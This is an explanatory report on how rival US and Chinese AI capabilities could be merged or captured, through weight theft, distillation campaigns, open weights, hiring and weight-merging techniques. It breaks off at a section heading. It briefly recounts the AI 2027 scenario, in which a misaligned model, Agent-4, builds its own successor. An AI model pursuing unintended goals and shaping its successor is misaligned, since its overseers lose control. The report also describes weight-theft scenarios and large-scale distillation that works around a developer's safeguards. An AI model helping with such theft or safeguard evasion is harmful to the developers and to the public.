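# How rival nations' AI capabilities could be merged or captured

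## What there is to merge or capture

The United States and China are rivals, and they build almost all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The two sides' systems could still come under unified direction in three ways. In a merger, the two sides agree to direct their AI capabilities jointly. The two governments might, for instance, put their largest data centres under a joint board that decides which models run there. In a capture, one side obtains the other's models, methods, chips or staff and uses them itself, as when an intelligence service copies a rival's model and runs the copy at home. In subordination, one side keeps its AI systems, but they depend on the rival or serve its interests. For example, a government whose ministries rely on AI hosted in a rival's data centres depends on that rival, which can switch the service off.

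Only a merger needs the consent of both sides. Subordination may happen without anyone deciding on it, since a country can drift into it through years of convenient purchases.

Much of the interest in this subject comes from people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. If they are right, a lead in AI could turn into lasting dominance, and a deal or a theft shortly before superintelligence arrives could decide who gains that dominance.

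The most detailed accounts of how this might happen are three scenarios from the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes its forecasts as step-by-step stories. *AI 2027* (April 2025) follows OpenBrain, the leading American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. OpenBrain's model Agent-4 turns out to be misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers intended. The story has two endings. In one, Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5. In the other, OpenBrain goes back to models it can monitor and eventually builds Safer-4. The Chinese superintelligence is DeepCent-2 in both. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) keeps OpenBrain, DeepCent and Agent-4 but adds two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. Elaris makes Elara-3, which is mostly aligned, and DeepCent's misaligned model is Deep-1, later Deep-2. *AI 2040: Plan A*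 (July 2026) recommends, rather than predicts, that the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

### The parts of a national capability

A national AI capability has six parts: the models' weights, the methods for training them, compute, data, skilled people, and the systems in which the AI is deployed. They change hands in very different ways.

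Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, stored in computer files. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. The owner still has the original, but may never learn of the copy and cannot get the copy back. Much of Chinese AI doesn't need to be stolen, because its developers offer "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone may download. These include the leading Chinese model in late November 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The best American models are closed, so weights stolen between the two countries would mostly go from America to China, and the theft would save China time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and computing, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026,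 which roughly indicates how much time.

Stolen weights also become outdated. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 but ninth by September, only because other companies had released newer models (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026). To keep up, a thief also needs the training methods: how to choose the data, arrange the training and correct the model's behaviour afterwards. Some of this is code, which can be copied as easily as weights. The rest is staff knowledge, which spreads when people change jobs, publish or work together. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, can transfer some of the second model's abilities without these methods. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling advanced American models, The Korea Times reports.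 Several leading Chinese laboratories deny it.

Compute (the chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI) has to be made, bought, borrowed or taken, because it can't be copied like a file. It is usually measured in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates by dividing a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute China has. Data centres can't be moved in this way, so only someone who controls the ground they stand on can seize them.

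Compute is the one technical input that a partner can lend and later take back. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies, and Chinese firms have rented capacity elsewhere in Asia. A country that joined a merger and kept its chips on its own soil could withdraw them if the deal broke down, but it could not take back weights or methods it had already shared.

Training data is as easy to copy as weights. The exception is the new data that customers keep producing, such as questions and corrections, which goes to whoever runs the service.

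Skilled people cannot be copied, and a researcher coerced by a foreign state is unlikely to do good research. Researchers move when they want to, and fewer now want to move to the United States or are able to. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports an 89% fall in the migration of AI talent there. But skilled people may not remain an asset separate from model weights for long. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's researchers end up watching AI agents do their jobs. Once that happens at a real laboratory, a thief who copies the agents' weights will also have its research staff, and can run as many copies of them as the available chips allow.

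The remaining part is deployment, meaning the products, offices, factories and weapons that use AI. An occupying army could seize some of this, but very little can be copied or carried off, since it consists of contracts and permissions as much as software. Deployment matters most for subordination. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, is already a mild case. It built its own coding model on top of a Chinese open-weight one, as The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* mentions. Cursor relies on Chinese work, but because it has the weights, it need not fear that anyone in China will cut it off. In the second scenario, the governments to which Washington offers Elara-3 would lack this protection, because they would use the model through the cloud, on American terms. More than a dozen of them refuse for roughly that reason.

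Neither the American nor the Chinese government owns most of the AI capability it would be merging. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three frontier champions in America and a changing group of dozens in China. A government would therefore first have to gather its country's AI from private companies, and Beijing would have more companies to gather it from. This spread also makes China's capability harder to capture, since no single theft would yield all of it.

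### The balance in 2026: models

When evaluators measure how long Chinese developers take to match American models, their estimates agree fairly well. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, every top model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have followed four to 14 months later, with an average of seven. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In July Britain's AI Security Institute put the leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

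Whether the gap is widening or narrowing is less certain than its size. CAISI saw it widening. The Decoder suspects CAISI of having a political agenda and points to an independent index from Artificial Analysis, on which the gap had held steady. The British institute saw the gap shrinking from the six to ten months at which it had stood for most of 2025. In late November, Tom's Hardware wrote that the lag could grow to nine months, as Chinese laboratories found it harder to rent advanced chips abroad and to distil American models. At that time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, though a recent change in how the index works accounts for some of the difference.

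The gap can look very small in test scores, which may understate it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concluded in April that the distance between the top models "has closed almost completely", and put it at 2.7%. In October, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 3% on LiveBench, a general benchmark. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. But DeepSeek ranked only sixth. If six models score that close together, the test is probably not separating them well, and half a year of progress may show up as a difference of two points.

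The gap between models is wider on harder tasks. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used a benchmark in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The leading American models averaged 76.2% and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models took full control of the target, the most severe level, in 20 of 41 cases, while Kimi K3 never did. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare the models' capabilities rather than what the public can get them to do.

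For merger and capture, measuring the gap in months is more useful because it shows how much time a thief or a partner would gain. A fair summary for 2026 is four to nine months, counting only released models. Laboratories also have newer systems they haven't released, and outsiders can't tell whether the gap between those is larger or smaller.

### The balance in 2026: compute

The gap in compute is much wider. Epoch AI estimated on 27 October 2026 that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's earlier *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Chinese companies' share at just over 5%. The lower figure counts compute by owner, not location, stops at the end of 2025, and leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad.

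On 6 November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the world's largest by that measure. Horinger has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, draws 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Colossus 2 draws about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Horinger therefore uses 18% as much power as Colossus 2, which means that the American site gets roughly two and a half times as much computing out of each megawatt. Chips limit the Chinese site rather than electricity, and Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Horinger should grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

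*AI 2027* describes a 2026 in which China has gathered a tenth of the world's AI compute in a single zone, about as much as one top American laboratory has. China's actual share is close to a tenth, but it is not concentrated in one zone. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers alone had brought eight times as much compute into China by the end of 2025 as Horinger holds today.

### Why the balance matters

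If the two countries pooled all their compute, then on the October shares the United States would go from 72% of the world's total to 82%, and China from 10% to 82%. The United States would also give up sole control of the compute it had before. Pooling models would be even more lopsided, because China's best model is half a year old and free to download, so it would add almost nothing. A country far ahead generally gains little capability from merging with one far behind, though there are exceptions in particular fields. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly level with the top American models in mathematics, for example.

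China may have other things to offer. It leads in energy infrastructure and AI publications, and installs nine times as many industrial robots as the United States, The Next Web reports from Stanford's index. These strengths would matter more if chips stopped being the bottleneck. China can also offer restraint. Axios' *First look* (2026), in its account of *AI 2040*, describes a "verified slowdown" between the two countries, in which each side gets the other's promise not to race and the means to check it. Washington has far more reason to bargain for China's restraint when China is seven months behind than it would if China were five years behind, because a close rival can frighten American companies into cutting corners on safety.

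By contrast, the further behind a country is, the more it gains by capturing the leader's models, up to the limit of what its chips can run. A country with a tenth of the world's compute that stole the leader's model could run far fewer copies of it than the leader, and would immediately start to fall behind again.

All of this also depends on how fast the field is moving. *AI 2027* supposes that a superhuman AI researcher would speed up AI research 25-fold. At that rate, a seven-month lead would equal more than fourteen years of research at the old pace, and terms both sides had thought fair could be out of date within weeks. The side that is behind therefore has good reason to press for a deal early, while it still has something to trade.

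## Acquiring a rival's models and methods

A developer that is behind can acquire a rival's AI capability by stealing the weights, training its own model on the rival model's outputs, downloading weights the rival has published, or buying, licensing or hiring what it lacks. All four save time, but how long the benefit lasts depends mainly on how fast the developer can improve what it has acquired.

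### What a single copy is worth

If a laggard's best model matches what the leader had six months ago, the backward-looking gap is six months. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 uses this term in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, and most published estimates measure this gap. The forward-looking gap is the time the laggard will need to reach the leader's present level, which will be more than six months if the laggard works more slowly than the leader did.

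If the laggard starts six months behind and makes *r* months' worth of progress each month while the leader makes one, the gap after *t* months is 6 + (1 − *r*)*t* months. If the laggard copies the leader's model at the start and can use it immediately, the gap is (1 − *r*)*t* months.

If the laggard has as much compute as the leader and uses it equally well, *r* is 1, and a single theft closes the gap permanently. If it has less compute and works at half the leader's speed (a convenient figure, not an estimate), it is three months behind six months after copying. After a year it is six months behind, the same gap as before the theft. Without the copy, it would by then have been twelve months behind.

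Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind on average since 2023, by Epoch AI's index, with far less compute. At a constant half speed, they would have fallen further behind every year. A likely reason they haven't is that followers learn from leaders, and have more to learn the further behind they are. To allow for this, we can assume the gap grows by half a month per month when it is zero, then more slowly as it widens, levelling off at six months. With copying included, the gap after *t* months is then 6(1 − e^(−*t*/12)) months.

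| Months after copying | Gap with equal compute | Gap at half speed | Gap at half speed when learning from the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 6 | 3.8 |
| 24 | 0 | 12 | 5.2 |

In the last column, the laggard would have stayed six months behind without the copy. The benefit of copying is therefore six months at first, about two months after a year, and less than one month after two years.

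In practice, the laggard in the example may need time to get the copy working. If that takes three months, the leader will be three months ahead by the time the copy is usable, and even equal compute won't close that gap. If AI triples the speed of research on both sides, a laggard moving at half the leader's speed will fall the same six months' worth of progress behind again in four months instead of twelve.

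### Stealing the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished model, including abilities the developer has not yet released. The thief can retrain it and strip out its safeguards, but still lacks the developer's training methods and compute. The model might also secretly still serve the developer.

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set the usual yardstick for protecting weights in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND. It has five security levels (SLs), which differ in the attacker that a laboratory could probably stop:

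- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: capable hackers who are not trying especially hard.
- SL3: criminal syndicates and disloyal staff.
- SL4: the ordinary operations of the most capable states.
- SL5: the same states when the theft is a top priority.

Laboratories do not announce their security level, but in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might be starting on SL4. If that is right, a typical leading laboratory could not count on stopping a foreign intelligence service that badly wanted its model. This will not change quickly. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) aims for SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and its first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because those take years to plan.

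*AI 2027* describes what such a theft might achieve. In its scenario, OpenBrain has reached SL3 by the middle of 2026. Chinese intelligence thinks it can still steal the weights, but perhaps only once, since OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. Chinese leaders have to choose between stealing Agent-1 immediately, which would speed up their research by nearly half, and waiting for a better model that they might by then be unable to steal. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which triples the pace of OpenBrain's work on algorithms.

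OpenBrain detects the transfer too late to prevent it. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage because China has isolated its main data centre from outside networks. DeepCent needs about a month to get Agent-2 running efficiently on its mixture of chips, and uses Agent-2 for much of that work.

By then the copy is already out of date, because OpenBrain retrains Agent-2 every day and the thieves hold only one day's version. In March OpenBrain produces Agent-3 using algorithmic breakthroughs that the stolen files don't contain. OpenBrain also has twice DeepCent's compute. The theft gives China a much faster research programme but not the lead, much as in the half-speed case above. Even so, the scenario favours the thief, since DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's compute only because China has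 gathered its chips in one place, which the real China has not done.

A laggard that stole training methods rather than weights would gain more slowly but could keep gaining, because better methods raise its own speed, *r*, and so improve every later model. Methods are also harder to guard. In a later report that extends its security levels to algorithmic insights, RAND points out that weights can be kept on a few secure servers, while an insight can leak in a conversation. RAND still thinks that practical steps would cut the risk substantially, and that many laboratories may already be taking the basic ones.

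### Training on a rival's outputs

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, which a rival can buy from the teacher's owner without breaking into its systems. In the original technique, the student learns to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next word. Customers of a closed model don't see those probabilities, so an outsider has to train on the text the model writes. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, draws this distinction in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* and prefers to call the outsider's method training on synthetic data.

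Companies often distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and the same technique can combine the abilities of two models in a third. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model secretly and in breach of its terms of service. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China.

In February 2026 OpenAI warned American lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to replicate its models, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in 'industrial-scale' campaign*. The same month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In April Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science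 and technology office, made the accusations official in a memo. In June Anthropic also accused Alibaba of holding 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

In the summer Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent then warned of sanctions and placement on the Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology. TechCentral reported both statements in *Beijing warns of retaliation over US threats to Chinese AI firms*. The joint advisory of 8 September named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and described distillation as the core of their strategy. The agencies alleged that Moonshot alone had drawn on 18 American models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

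Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also from September, has the most detailed figures. It accuses seven Chinese laboratories and gives totals for five.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
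| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they aren't a fair way to rank the companies. DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's, and in those two weeks it had about eighty times as many exchanges as Anthropic had attributed to it in February.

Anthropic's account differs somewhat from the White House's. Anthropic says the campaigns targeted its Opus models, which are less capable than Fable. It describes only one attempt on Fable in detail, by Zhipu, which wanted the model's cybersecurity skills and gave up when Anthropic's safeguards got in the way. This doesn't refute the charge that Moonshot distilled Fable, but the charge depends mostly on information that the government says it has.

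China's commerce ministry called the September allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-owned Global Times). Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture. The ministry and Moonshot mostly disputed whether the copying was wrong or whether it mattered, and gave no competing figures. The charge of a double standard has some merit, since American AI companies are themselves being sued for training on copyrighted work, as CyberScoop points out. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported restrictions on selling them chips, which is a reason to seek independent confirmation of its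 claims.

Copying a rival's model can also give the rival information. Anthropic says that Moonshot silently passed nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and sent back Claude's answers as if Moonshot's model, Kimi, had written them. One of those customers, who Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance footage from cameras in Chengdu, which therefore ended up with an American company.

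### How much ability transfers

The number of exchanges reflects the copiers' effort but doesn't measure how much they learned. Lambert converts the February figures into tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. The comparable training set for Olmo 3 had 20 billion. He concludes that the data Moonshot and MiniMax collected could meaningfully improve a model, while DeepSeek's share was negligible. At the same rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Not all of that would be training text, because developers also used Claude to grade answers and clean up data.

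In a controlled experiment, *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on worked solutions from three commercial models. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, rose from 0.76% to between 52% and 55%. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it only to 3.43%, so nearly all of the gain came from seeing the steps. On the harder MATH test, the best score was 16.33%, compared with 11.25% from training on answers alone. Some of the GSM8K gain may come from the model learning how to set out an answer, since a starting score below 1% on school arithmetic suggests that weak reasoning was not the only problem. The MATH result is probably a more realistic guide to how a very small model trained this way performs on difficult material.

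Larger student models keep much more of the original model's ability. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with Qwen models trained on its outputs. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scores 79.8%, while a student with 32 billion parameters scores 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scores 28.9%. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, they score 71.5%, 62.1% and 33.8% respectively. If about 4 billion tokens are enough for this kind of transfer, the Chinese developers had far more text than they needed and were limited by how well they could use it.

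Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer match a broad range of abilities with several times less compute. It doubts that the reduction reaches tenfold, roughly the compute disadvantage many Chinese companies face. Distillation is therefore a partial substitute for chips. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) reported in November that the growing use of distillation could undercut American chip controls. Anthropic replies that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips, so the controls limit distillation as well.

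A student model that matches its teacher's test score may still lack some of the teacher's abilities. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that two models can answer the same number of questions correctly and still fail on different inputs, use tools differently or decline to answer in different cases. The copier may have unknowingly lost anything that the test does not measure. Safeguards are one likely loss, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* raises this concern about models that Chinese institutions have distilled from Western ones for military and police work.

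The April White House memo claimed that distilled copies don't replicate the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, and gave the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample. A distilled model can surpass the model it was distilled from because distillation is only one stage of training. The best models now also learn by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and improves from its own successes and failures. Lambert explains that another model's text can't replace those attempts, so the developer has to supply its own compute and training tasks.

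For the same reason, he doesn't consider distillation crucial to what Chinese laboratories have achieved. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise describes frontier models' outputs as an efficient starting point for reasoning but far from the main driver of Chinese progress. The American agencies hold nearly the opposite view. The evidence so far favours the middle position that distillation probably saves these companies a good deal of compute and some months, but that a company relying on it alone would not be producing models like theirs.

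A better test may be under way. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported in October that, on early evidence, new defences had cut the data distillers could harvest by 90 to 99%. If distillation is the core of Chinese strategy, the gap should widen noticeably over the next few model generations. The result will be hard to interpret, because Chinese companies are also losing access to rented chips and can still try to distil other American models.

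A developer can repeat distillation more easily than theft. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. But a developer can't start distilling a model this way until it is released. If training then takes three months, a developer that relied on distillation alone would always be at least three months behind the best public model, and further behind any better model the leader kept private. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. Withholding the best models is thus a strong defence, though an expensive one for a company that makes its money by selling access.

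### Using published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, a rival can download the same files that a spy would otherwise have to steal. The rival does not get the training data or the developer's unpublished methods, although Chinese laboratories often describe their methods in papers. It also does not get the next version unless the developer publishes that too.

The countries furthest behind gain the most from open-weight models. A country whose own models were two years behind the frontier could download an open-weight model and be about four months behind, based on Epoch AI's average for 2026, paying only for the chips to run it. As long as developers keep publishing these models, it can repeat this with every release and never fall far behind, even if its own researchers contribute nothing. But it would have no control over whether or when the next model was released.

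The United States also gains from its rival's models, though less. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, cites a report in which the share of new open-model adaptations based on Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. It also describes an American laboratory, Thinking Machines, distilling a Chinese model by using data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. Thinking Machines could do this legally because Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5.

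Published research helps leaders as well as followers, which limits how much it can shift the balance between them. Epoch AI observes that if both sides gain equally from the same technique, a tenfold difference in compute remains tenfold. A Chinese laboratory that publishes an efficient new technique may help an American company more than itself, because the American company has more chips to use it on.

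A handful of companies decide whether to keep releasing open models, and their policies change. Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success with R1, while Alibaba has recently shown signs of keeping more of its work closed. In America, Meta once argued publicly for open models but has since moved away from them, though it may publish some versions later. The US government could also make Chinese models harder to use. By mid-October 2026, it had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, but *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes narrower measures, such as bans on government procurement. Neither company decisions nor government restrictions can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

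### Buying, licensing and hiring

Buying the company that made a model can bring the weights, methods, data and customers, along with the staff who know how these fit together. No other route offers as much. The buyer may still lack compute if the company rented its chips, and staff can resign after the sale. An acquisition is also the easiest route for a government to block, since a large company can hardly be sold in secret.

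A licence transfers less. If relations break down, a customer licensed to run the model on its own machines can still physically do so, but the developer can cut off a customer that only sends queries. Either way, the customer stays at the level of the licensed model until the developer agrees to an upgrade.

China moved to control such transfers on 16 October 2026, when it proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), but not foreigners' use of those models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry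 says most AI technology will remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

These rules would most affect private transfers of work that a Chinese company has not published. Foreigners could still download the models already released and train on the outputs of the others. But even simplified licensing would give Beijing a say in future open-weight releases, which companies have so far decided for themselves. If Beijing used that power to hold back the best models, foreign users would keep the models they had but start to fall behind, as in the half-speed column of the table.

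Hiring a rival's researchers is the slowest of the lawful routes, but its benefits may last the longest. Researchers who change employers should not bring model weights with them, but they bring a sense of which experiments are worth running and which have already failed. That knowledge speeds up the new employer's work and stays useful after any particular model is obsolete. It does become dated, because the researchers no longer hear what their old laboratory is discovering.

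Higher pay draws AI researchers mainly from China to the United States. Epoch AI puts junior researchers' pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and at $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for living costs, the American salaries are about twice as high. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

Sometimes a rival can reproduce an advance without hiring anyone, because knowing that it is possible is enough. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes with several times less compute. Yet the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they can't learn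 everything they need from their rivals.

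## Combining two AI systems technically

Someone who has two AI systems, whether by agreement or by theft, can run them side by side without combining them. Combining them is worthwhile only if the result performs better than the stronger of the two. To combine them, engineers can blend their weights into one model, train a new model on the outputs of both, send each task to whichever model suits it, or have the models work together.

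### Averaging the weights

The simplest blend is an average, number by number. If θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the weights of two models, the merged model has the weights

θ = (θ₁ + θ₂) / 2

Engineers can merge two models by averaging their weights, the numerical values learned in training. The merged model is the same size as either original and takes no more computation to run. Engineers mostly merge models that started as copies of the same trained model and then went through separate further training, or fine-tuning. *Model soups* (2022) found that averaging several such models often produces a better model than picking the best one.

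A related method adds up what each descendant has learned. Subtracting the ancestor's weights, θ₀, from a descendant's leaves a "task vector", τ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀, which records everything the fine-tuning changed. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) adds two or more of these vectors back to the ancestor:

θ = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂

The multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly each change applies. Setting both to ½ gives the plain average again. Setting both to 1 applies each change in full, and the merged model can often do both tasks.

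In *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) explain why common ancestry matters so much for merging. A model's loss measures its errors. Under standard assumptions, averaging two models' weights produces a model whose loss exceeds the average of the originals' losses by at most *Kd*²/8, where *d* is the distance between the two sets of weights and *K* limits how sharply the loss can curve. Doubling *d* therefore quadruples this maximum increase. Fine-tuning moves the weights only slightly, so *d* is small for two models fine-tuned from the same ancestor.

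Merging can fail even when the models share a common ancestor. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, found that certain pairs of tasks ruined the merged model whichever merging method they used. Collapse was most likely when the two tasks needed incompatible internal representations. The amount of conflict between the weight changes barely predicted it.

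Some American and Chinese models share a base model, because companies in both countries adapt Alibaba's open Qwen models. Averaging the weights of two such adaptations might well merge them, but it would not merge Claude with Kimi, because Anthropic and Moonshot trained those models separately. Even if Moonshot did distil Claude, as Anthropic alleges, averaging would not work, because distillation copies a model's behaviour but does not reproduce the arrangement of its weights.

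The weights of two models can't be averaged if their architectures differ, because the weights don't pair up. Averaging also fails for separately trained models with identical architectures. Suppose that in one model the first unit of a layer responds to dates and the second to names, while in the other model the roles are reversed. Averaging produces two units that each respond weakly to both. A layer of *n* units has *n*! orderings that all compute the same thing, and nothing makes two separate training runs arrive at the same one.

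### Aligning separately trained networks

If averaging two networks fails because their units are ordered differently, an engineer can try reordering one network's units to match the other's first. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) did this with two small image classifiers and could then blend them in any proportion without raising the loss. They also described a case in which no reordering helps.

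Reordering alone is not enough to merge language models well. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, trained two small GPT-2-type models from scratch on the same collection of books. They then measured the "loss barrier", the largest rise in loss above the originals' level as one model is gradually blended into the other. Plain averaging gave a barrier of 4.35. A learned reordering reduced it to 1.58, and also allowing rotations of the models' internal coordinates reduced it to 0.41. In the usual units, a barrier of 4.35 means that the blend gives the correct next word roughly one 77th of the probability that the originals give it, and 0.41 means about two thirds.

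This is an impressive geometric result, but even a loss barrier of zero would only make the merged model about as good as the models it combines. The two models were also trained on the same text, so each contained little that the other lacked.

Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, present a method for merging networks that have learned different things. They reorder the units of one network so that the two interfere with each other as little as possible, rather than matching similar units, and then add the weights together. If the networks are wide enough, the merged network can perform both computations. They merged a classifier of handwritten digits with a classifier of clothing, and the merged network's predictions came close to those from running both and adding up their scores. These networks are tiny compared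 with a language model, and the method in effect packs two models into one rather than producing a more capable model.

At a more realistic size, Fan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging*, merged two Qwen2.5 models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. They padded the smaller model with zeros and inactive layers to match the larger one's shape, then mixed the two. Across 16 benchmarks, the originals averaged 70.4% and 74.2%, and the best mixture reached 75.3%. All the mixtures they tried took only 2% or 4% of their weights from one of the two models, because mixtures closer to equal often collapsed. Some of the one-point gain may be luck, since the team kept whichever mixture scored best. Both models also came from the same developer and family.

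Merging across families has so far helped weak models more than strong ones. *Transport and Merge* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) matches units in two different architectures by how they respond to the same texts, then uses those matches to transfer parts of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into a 1-billion-parameter Malaysian model. After some further training, the small model gained between 3.3 and 6.5 points on five groups of Malay-language questions. Light mixing again worked best, at a strength of around 5% to 15%.

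*Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the case of two rival developers, because it combines Meta's Llama with Alibaba's Qwen. The researchers trained versions of both models to extract information such as names and relationships from text, then used another network to transfer what the Qwen versions had learned to the Llama versions. The fused model scored 71.4 on F1, a measure of accuracy out of 100, compared with 63.2 for an older method based on distillation. But Llama specialists trained separately for each task scored 78.4 and Qwen specialists scored 84.4, so anyone who already had the Qwen specialists would do better to use them unchanged.

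### Training one model on the outputs of both

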